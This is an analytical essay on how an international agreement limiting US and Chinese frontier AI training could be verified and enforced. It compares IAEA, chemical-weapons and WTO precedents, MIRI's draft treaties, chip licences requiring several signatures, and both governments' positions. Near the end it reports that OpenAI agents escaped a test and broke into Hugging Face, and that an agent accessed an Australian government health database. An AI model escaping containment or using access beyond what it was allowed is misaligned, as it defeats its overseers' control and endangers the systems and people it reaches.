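Here V is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. If V is 1.5 and d is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if w is at least 74%. Fast detection would keep w close to 50%, because the other side could start racing almost at once.

The result depends on how much leaders value winning. If they valued it at 2.5, cheating would be worthwhile even with a 50% chance of winning, since 2.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 is 1.125. Inspectors can shorten a cheater's head start, but they cannot change how much a government values winning or how dangerous it thinks the race is.

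Aarne and Petrie also warn of a sudden collapse. Under an agreement that relies on verification alone, both countries would keep large stocks of unrestricted chips, which they could use for forbidden training as soon as the agreement broke down. A narrower right of reply might reduce that danger. For example, if China trained one model above the limit, the agreement might let the United States train one of the same size while inspections continued in both countries. The agreement would then survive, although two oversized models would be worse than one.

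### Agencies whose members have no veto

Russia and China have repeatedly lost votes on Iran in the IAEA's Board of Governors. In June 2024 they cast the only two votes against censuring Iran, with twenty in favor and twelve abstentions, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. A year later the Board found Iran in non-compliance with nineteen votes in favor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that only Niger joined Russia and China in opposing the referral of September 2026. A finding against the United States or China would be harder to reach, because the accused state would pressure every member of the Board.

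Iran has also shown how a state can withhold evidence. Before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site but has not been able to check, Al-Monitor reported in September 2026. The IAEA's Board could still act, because failing to cooperate with inspectors is itself a breach. An AI agreement could adopt the same rule, so that a government that closed a data centre to inspectors would be in violation whatever was happening inside. Other governments would then have a finding of violation, but they would not know how far any forbidden work had gone.

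The Board's finding did little to restrain Iran. The Iranian government immediately said it would build another enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025).

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for getting evidence. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes. In principle, this would suit an AI agreement well, since neither Washington nor Beijing could block an inspection. But no party requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish or malicious, and may face a similar demand in return.

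Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have voted against states with powerful friends, and even against a permanent member of the Security Council. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights, despite Russian opposition. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council. Neither measure did its target much harm, and the convention's organisation can go further only by recommending action to governments or turning to the UN.

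A great power can also pressure an agency where it has no veto. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the convention's members to dismiss the organisation's head, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. Washington, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, had threatened to withhold its share. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but Bustani had already lost the post. An AI agency would be just as exposed to this pressure if the United States and China paid for most of it. Its founders could reduce the risk by collecting several years' funding in advance and making its head hard to remove.

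### Retaliation that nobody can vote down

The World Trade Organization (WTO) comes closest to making penalties automatic. When a panel of trade experts finds that a member has broken the rules, the other members adopt the ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, a procedure called negative consensus. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods, and it gets permission under the same procedure. The loser can contest the amount before arbitrators but cannot block the request. In May 2026, the European Union was objecting to such a request from Indonesia, according to *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

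The United States found a way around this without changing the rule on retaliation. A losing state can appeal, and members cannot adopt a ruling until the appeal is over. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and assigns three members to each case. WTO members fill the seats by ordinary consensus, so one objection is enough to leave a seat empty. St. James reports in *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* that the United States has blocked every appointment since 2017, complaining of judicial overreach in cases such as Brazil's challenge to American cotton subsidies. By 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear a new case. A losing state can now postpone its penalty indefinitely by filing an appeal that no one can hear.

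The United States has used this escape itself, appealing to the empty Appellate Body against a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits in a case that China had brought (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). On 24 February 2026 it blocked, for the 95th time, a request from 130 countries to fill the body's seats. By late June it had refused 98 times (Kanth, 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*). Negative consensus still exists. In April the United States agreed that two other members could delay the adoption of a ruling in their dispute, and noted that negative consensus would apply later unless one of them appealed first (USTR, 2026, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*).

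An AI agreement would have the same weakness if any step between a violation and its penalty needed the accused state's consent. China might block the appointment of judges or refuse to approve a budget for inspections, and the United States might decline to renew the agency's list of experts. The drafters would need a default for each of these steps. For instance, judges could stay in office until their successors arrived, and an appeal could lapse if nobody decided it within sixty days.

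WTO penalties would also be too small. A state that wins a dispute may retaliate only up to the value of the trade it has lost, so a state that breaks the rules risks little more than it gained. In 2019 arbitrators allowed China to retaliate against the United States by up to about $3.6 billion a year, well under one per cent of the trade between them. An equivalent penalty for a forbidden training run would be hard to calculate, because the main harm might be a danger that had not yet materialised.

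### Two drafts of a superintelligence agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, has written the most detailed proposal for binding both countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s would have to move to a monitored site.

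MIRI's *Summary* suggests that the United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council and might remain the only ones. The Council acts only when all its members agree, and each member can veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates inspections and updates the limits. The two leading developers would therefore have much the same power to protect themselves as they have in the Security Council.

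The draft gives several reasons for this. Decision-making should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", since no agreement can work without both countries, and powerful states will join only if it serves their security. A small Council can also revise the rules faster than a large one, which matters in a field that changes quickly. Finally, requiring consensus makes it harder to relax the limits under short-term pressure. If an American government wanted to raise the cap on training to please its companies, China could block the change.

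The veto works differently when one of the two is accused. Suppose American intelligence discovers an undeclared data centre in China. The United States notifies China, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can ask for a challenge inspection, which would require China to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, and nothing in the draft requires China to stand aside, so China can block it. China can also block a formal finding that it broke the agreement. Without that finding, the Council cannot order extra monitoring, make China give up chips or call for sanctions.

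MIRI's draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets an inspection go ahead unless a very large majority votes to stop it. The draft instead allows the accused state to stop an inspection alone.

The United States could act without the Council, however. Both countries would run their own verification with satellites and intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned. Parties would promise to offer asylum to whistleblowers and not to hide their activities from this surveillance. If the United States then had credible evidence of a forbidden project in China, Article XII would let it take "Protective Actions" without the Council's approval. It should normally begin with measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Council. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project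 with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb the site.

MIRI took a different approach in an earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). That draft had a fifteen-member Executive Council, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected states. Each member had one vote and none had a veto. Most decisions, including whether to approve a challenge inspection, took a simple majority. If accused, the United States could therefore have lost the vote 14 to 1. It would still have had some influence over the inspection, because under the same site's *Article X* inspectors needed the inspected country's approval.

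The article on protective actions changed between the two drafts mainly in who judges the action afterwards. The earlier *Article XII* gives each party the same right to act alone, lists the same measures and also makes the other parties promise not to retaliate. In that draft, a majority of the Council's fifteen members could find that an attack had been unnecessary or disproportionate, and the Council reported to a conference of all the parties. In the later draft, that finding presumably needs consensus, so if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre by mistake, it could veto the finding that it had abused its rights.

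The earlier draft is better at producing a finding that other countries might trust. Neither draft gives its Council a way to force a great power to comply, so in both, enforcement ends with one state acting against another. The later draft is more realistic about this, and its parallel surveillance would make evidence hard to withhold. But it leaves the greatest danger in place, because a country whose data centres had just been bombed would be unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate.

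Cutting off chips is a less dangerous way to penalize a state without a Council vote. The few governments that control the supply could stop deliveries without the accused state's consent. Like UN sanctions, though, a cutoff would hold back later projects more than a training run already in progress. China is less able to deny chips to American companies, but it has leverage over other materials. In 2025 it restricted rare earth exports during a trade dispute, and Washington lifted some of its own export restrictions to restore supplies.

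Sabotage could punish a violation much faster. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that rival states might deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. Such threats require good intelligence but no Security Council vote, and each side could make them. However, they may lead to war. If a cyberattack failed, the attacker would have to choose between accepting the violation and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Either side might also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack, or an attack on one project for the start of a wider war.

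### Chips that need several signatures

Aarne and Petrie describe a way to build the penalty into the hardware. Each AI chip would come with a second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case, that checked what the chip was doing and could block forbidden work. This processor would accept new rules only if at least k of the n parties had approved them with their own cryptographic signatures, an arrangement called "k of n".

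Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, India and Japan each hold one signature, and any three can change the rules. If the United States wants to raise the cap on training, it needs two other parties to agree, and China cannot stop it alone. Blocking the change takes at least three refusals, because if only two parties refused, the other three could still sign. In general, when k of n parties must sign, blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few.

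In this example, neither the United States nor China has a veto, and the other three members could impose a rule on both. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major powers would accept this and expect them to demand enough votes each to block a change alone. One solution is to give the United States and China three votes each and the others one each, with seven of the nine votes needed for a change. Either country could then block a change alone, but the two together would still need one of the others to pass one.

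The rules on the chips could also expire, perhaps every three months, and the chips would then lock unless the parties renewed the rules. A related mechanism would give particular chips an operating licence, so the parties could stop one country's chips while everyone else's kept running. Suppose the five parties have to renew the licence for American chips, and inspectors find that an American company has broken the cap. Whether those chips keep running would depend on how many of the five must sign the renewal.

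| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | It can renew its own licence |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | It needs two other parties |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | Any other party can stop its chips |

If a licence needed three signatures, the European Union, India and Japan could stop the American chips by declining to sign. The chips would lock when the licence ran out, so the three would not have to agree on sanctions or persuade companies to apply them. Losing most of its computing power would matter even to the United States. If one signature were enough, the accused state could always protect itself by signing.

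The technology does not yet exist in a form that rival governments would trust. China and the United States would each worry that the other's engineers had hidden a back door in the second processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides might design it together, or that each might build its own processor and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Even then, the millions of chips already in use would lack these controls, and a country that could make its own chips might secretly produce more without them.

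Controls that one country can break could be worse than no controls. If China found a way to disable the locks on its own chips, it could withhold renewal from everyone else and become the only country with a working AI industry. A group of parties might also threaten to withhold renewal to force concessions on an unrelated matter. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules when the parties cannot agree on new ones. They also think an agreement based on verification alone might be more stable, since each side could respond at once to the other's cheating.

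*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments design their AI agents to refuse any instruction that would break a particular treaty, so that compliance would not depend on a later decision to punish. This might restrain what a government did with its agents, but it would do less to enforce a limit on training, because a government that wanted to break the limit could use people or another model instead.

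### How the designs measure up

| Design | Can the accused withhold evidence? | Does it vote on the finding? | Is a fresh decision needed? | Cost to a great power | Short of war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-style reciprocity | Yes, once inspections end | No, but there is no neutral finding | Only by the other party | Loss of the treaty's benefits | Yes |
| IAEA Board | Yes, but doing so is a breach | Yes, if it has a seat, without a veto | Yes, by the Security Council | Slight | Yes |
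| Chemical Weapons Convention | Not lawfully | Not on a challenge inspection | Yes | Slight | Yes |
| WTO | Seldom, since most trade measures are public | No, but it can appeal to an empty court | No, once members adopt the ruling | Limited to the harm done | Yes |
| MIRI's 2025 agreement | With difficulty | Yes, with a veto, though others can act without a finding | Only by the state that acts | Potentially very high | Not reliably |
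| Chips with 3-of-5 licences | Only on hidden or altered chips | It has one signature of five | No; the licence expires | Very high | Probably |
| Denial of chip supplies | Depends on separate inspections | No | By each supplier | High, but slow | Yes |
| Sabotage | Depends on intelligence | No | Only by the attacker | High | Not reliably |

Existing institutions are strongest at gathering evidence and making findings, for which the new proposals still depend on inspectors or spies. For example, if a challenge inspection under a rule like the Chemical Weapons Convention's found a violation, other parties could refuse to renew the violator's chip licence. They could then enforce the agreement without a Security Council vote or an air strike.

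Shutting down chips when their licences expire would probably stop short of war, but it might feel like an attack if the same chips also ran American hospitals, banks or air defences. The parties could reduce this risk by applying the licences only to chips used for AI research and letting other chips keep running approved models.

### A veto over punishment and a veto over permission

The United States and China can each veto punishment in the Security Council. A forbidden training run continues until the Council agrees to act, so disagreement helps the violator. An agreement could instead require both countries' permission before a run starts. Under MIRI's draft, a training run above 10²² operations cannot begin until an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, have approved it in writing. Disagreement would then block the run, which helps the country that is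 worried about it.

Under MIRI's draft, China could veto an American training run in advance, but if the run went ahead anyway, the United States could veto the Security Council's finding against it. The earlier draft let a run go ahead if the agency had not replied within thirty days, unless the agency asked for more time. The later draft always requires explicit approval.

Requiring permission also reduces what a state gains by hiding evidence. Under MIRI's rules, a monitored site has to shut down if inspectors cannot confirm what its chips are doing. A government that turned inspectors away would therefore lose the lawful use of its chips. Under the nuclear model, it can keep its plants running while diplomats argue about access.

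For a similar reason, Aarne and Petrie suggest that it may be right to let any major power veto the development of advanced AI, since the technology could affect the survival of all humanity. They do not expect governments to use this veto often. It would mainly give a country that was falling behind leverage to persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology. A country with that leverage would also have less reason to attack its rival's data centres while it still could.

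But a veto over permission could be abused. China could reject every large American training run to help its own companies catch up, and the United States could reject China's in return. Large training runs would then probably stop in both countries. That would suit MIRI, which wants development to stop, but it would defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to allow most training under a high limit. Such an agreement could approve routine runs automatically and keep the veto for runs that went well beyond anything trained before.

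Without controls in the chips themselves, an inspector's refusal of permission also can't physically stop a training run. The United States could ignore the Chinese inspector and start the run, and China would still have to work out how to punish it. But China would at least know about the violation from the first day and could respond before the model was finished.

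## Would Washington and Beijing accept limits on themselves?

Neither the United States nor China has publicly agreed to let foreign inspectors examine its AI developers, or to accept penalties for exceeding a shared limit. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI outright. China wants the United Nations to lead global AI governance, but its representatives have not offered to open Chinese companies to inspection in the Security Council's debates on AI.

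An agreement can bind the United States and China only if both consent. Either can stay out of a treaty, veto a Council resolution that sets up snapback penalties, or forbid its companies to use chips with built-in controls. An American president also needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal.

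A government can support cooperation on AI, such as shared research, incident reports or a UN forum, and still refuse every limit on its own developers.

### The American position

The United States has not always opposed discussing AI in the Security Council. In December 2024, under President Biden, it convened the Council's second formal meeting on the subject, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

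The Trump administration took a harder line at the 24 September 2025 debate organised by South Korea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He also called concern about "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation that endangered progress, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

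France brought the Security Council back to AI on 23 September 2026, for its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains that France justified the meeting by arguing that AI spreads knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. An agency that referred a violation to the Council would need a similar argument to show a threat to the peace.

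The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Council for safeguards. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and a fast system for reporting incidents, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems for states to evaluate frontier models and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel, called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

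Kratsios replied that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would encourage the technology instead of reining it in (Xinhua, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*).

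Kratsios's tone changed more than the policy did between the two Council meetings. In 2026 he treated loss of control as a concern that deserved an answer and accepted that governments would discuss it. But he ruled out any new global structure, whereas a year earlier he had rejected only "centralized control." He had already taken the broader position in February, when he told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

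Kratsios's speeches leave some room for a treaty with China alone, because it would not be a global structure. Trump's promise not to rein in AI is a bigger obstacle, because it counts against any limit, whoever supervises it.

### The Chinese position

At the 2025 debate, China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the Security Council's role in global AI governance "indispensable". He asked for ethical norms and accountability mechanisms with clear lines of responsibility, and said AI must remain under human control. He did not say who would hold Chinese developers to account. Russia, though often China's partner in the Council, doubted that AI in general fell within the Council's mandate and complained that Western states had too many seats.

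China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, largely repeated Ma's position on 23 September 2026. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and hoped for an early global framework with broad support, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. His only demand for forceful action was against terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs that misuse AI, rather than states.

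Fu also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China proposed, and invited more countries to join. The report of his speech does not mention any power for the organization to inspect or penalise developers.

At another Council debate on 24 November, Fu opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their affairs, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). An inspection that China had agreed to would not violate its sovereignty, but China could easily use the same language against an inspector who asked to see more than it wanted to show.

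The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. This position differs from that of the United States, but China risks little by taking it because it has a veto in the Council and many supporters in the General Assembly. Ma and Fu also both attacked technological barriers and the overuse of national security as a justification, a description that fits American chip controls. The rules they describe would restrict Washington's export policy more clearly than Chinese developers.

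### What they have agreed with each other

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails at the first meeting, in Beijing in May, but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

The two governments' September meeting in Washington produced written commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the passages on AI that each government published. Both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither defines an incident, requires governments to report one within a certain time, limits training, or provides for inspection.

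The two texts use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text calls it AI.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quoted Bessent as saying that AI "should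 not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Bessent's account of the agreement after the talks and says neither government has explained how it would work. Each government could decide for itself which military actions count as major, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a person had made a particular decision. The agreement concerns how armies use AI, so a country could keep to it while training models of any size.

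| Commitment | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Talks with the other about AI risks | Agreed in writing | Agreed in writing |
| A channel for AI incidents | Agreed in writing | Agreed in writing |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent described an agreement | Supports human control in its own statements |
| A leading role for the UN | Rejects it | Supports it |
| A shared limit on frontier training | Opposes reining AI in | Has not proposed one in the Council |
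| Foreign inspection of its own developers | Has not accepted it | Has not accepted it |
| Penalties for its own violations | Has not accepted them | Has not accepted them |

### Guterres's one-year deadline

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more than the two governments had agreed to. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about accidents and near misses. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

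The next day he told the Security Council that frontier AI needed common baselines and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". He said the companies that build AI must be held accountable, as companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had been, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

None of these reports mentions sanctions, referral to the Council or any other way to make a government comply. They also do not mention the agency modelled on the IAEA that Guterres backed in 2023. These omissions may make his proposal easier to accept, since China already supports a framework under the UN and the United States objects most strongly to international control. As a result, governments could also meet his deadline without deciding what would happen if one of the two leading developers broke the rules.

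Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would do most of the work. The United States and China can each veto a candidate for the post, which gives the next Secretary-General a reason to be careful with both.

### Reasons to accept a limit

Either government might accept a limit on itself in order to limit the other. For now, however, the United States can slow China down more easily through its controls on advanced chips, which it tightened again just before the Shenzhen meeting. As long as Washington thinks these controls work, it has less reason to offer limits on American companies in exchange for limits on Chinese ones.

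China is behind the United States in AI, so a cap on the largest training runs would restrict American developers first. But Beijing might fear that a low cap would keep it from catching up, and Washington would probably refuse a cap high enough for China to do so.

The two governments' interests are more alike when the fear is of losing control of AI, because the danger to each comes partly from its own laboratories. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the September Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

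A government that expected a forbidden training run to end this way, or worse, would see little gain in cheating. But these incidents did not persuade the Trump administration to accept international limits. A frightened government can also impose rules at home without inviting foreign inspectors. It needs the other country's restraint only if it fears that harm from a foreign accident would spread, or that it would lose the lead by slowing down alone.

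Domestic pressure in the United States is growing but divided. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In September Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. The agreement may have eased the pressure on Washington without giving the government new power over the companies.

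Public pressure is harder to observe in China. Chinese authorities published a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, with updated risk categories and recommended safeguards (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). Beijing evidently takes some of the risks seriously, but it can act on them through its own regulators.

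### Reasons to refuse

Inspectors who could confirm the size of a training run might also learn how a company designs its models and which of its customers are military. The Soviet Union feared similar exposure when it refused permanent inspectors in 1946. American companies have more to lose from leaked designs because they are ahead. Inspections in China could reveal how many restricted chips Chinese companies have and where they got them.

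Both governments also expect AI to strengthen their armed forces. Kratsios told the Council in 2025 that AI would have "revolutionary applications for war and for peace". China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military use of AI an "irreversible trend" in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). A limit on frontier training would be hard to confine to civilian uses, because an army can adapt a general-purpose model. Each country would therefore want strong evidence that the other was not secretly training a better model.

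Distrust makes compliance hard to verify. The United States would worry about data centres that China had not declared, and China would worry that American inspectors were spies. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that countries would need technical means to verify an agreement because they might not trust one another, and that researchers were working on software and hardware to do this. If a device could prove how much computing power a run had used without revealing the model, both sides would have less reason to resist inspection. But a government that wanted the military advantage for itself would still have reason to refuse limits.

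For now, both governments seem to have stronger reasons to refuse limits than to accept them. Opening a laboratory to inspectors means giving up some secrecy immediately, while the benefit depends on whether the rival keeps its word. A serious accident could change this quickly, especially if it harmed both countries and neither could blame the other. Governments do sometimes change their positions on inspection, but Moscow took four decades to go from refusing atomic inspectors to accepting inspectors under the INF Treaty.

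### What would show a change?

Another joint statement in favour of human control would be weak evidence, because it would require nothing new of either government. A published explanation of the Shenzhen understanding would be somewhat better, especially if it defined a major military action. The incident channel will be a more useful test. If Washington told Beijing about an embarrassing accident at an American company before journalists found out, or Beijing did the same for a Chinese one, that government would be accepting a real disadvantage for the sake of cooperation. Both could publish the number of reports they exchanged without giving the details.

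Joint testing would go further. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a Chinese institute could test the same two models, one from each country, and publish their results. China could also let experts from the new organisation in Shanghai examine a Chinese developer and report on it without Beijing's approval.

A government cannot credibly promise to stop a training run if its domestic law gives it no power to do so. In the United States, a law requiring licences for the largest runs would be a bigger step toward that power than the self-regulation agreement of September.

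The United States and China will have a chance to show their positions in 2027, when Britain takes over the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that he wanted the group to discuss a single set of global safety standards. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block them. If both accepted standards that included outside verification, they would go beyond anything they have agreed so far.

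The strongest sign that the two governments would accept limits would be a trial inspection. American and Chinese experts would each visit one data centre in the other's country. Even a short visit to a site chosen by the host would make each government decide what it was willing to show. A later agreement could let the visitors choose the site and treat a refusal to admit them as a violation.
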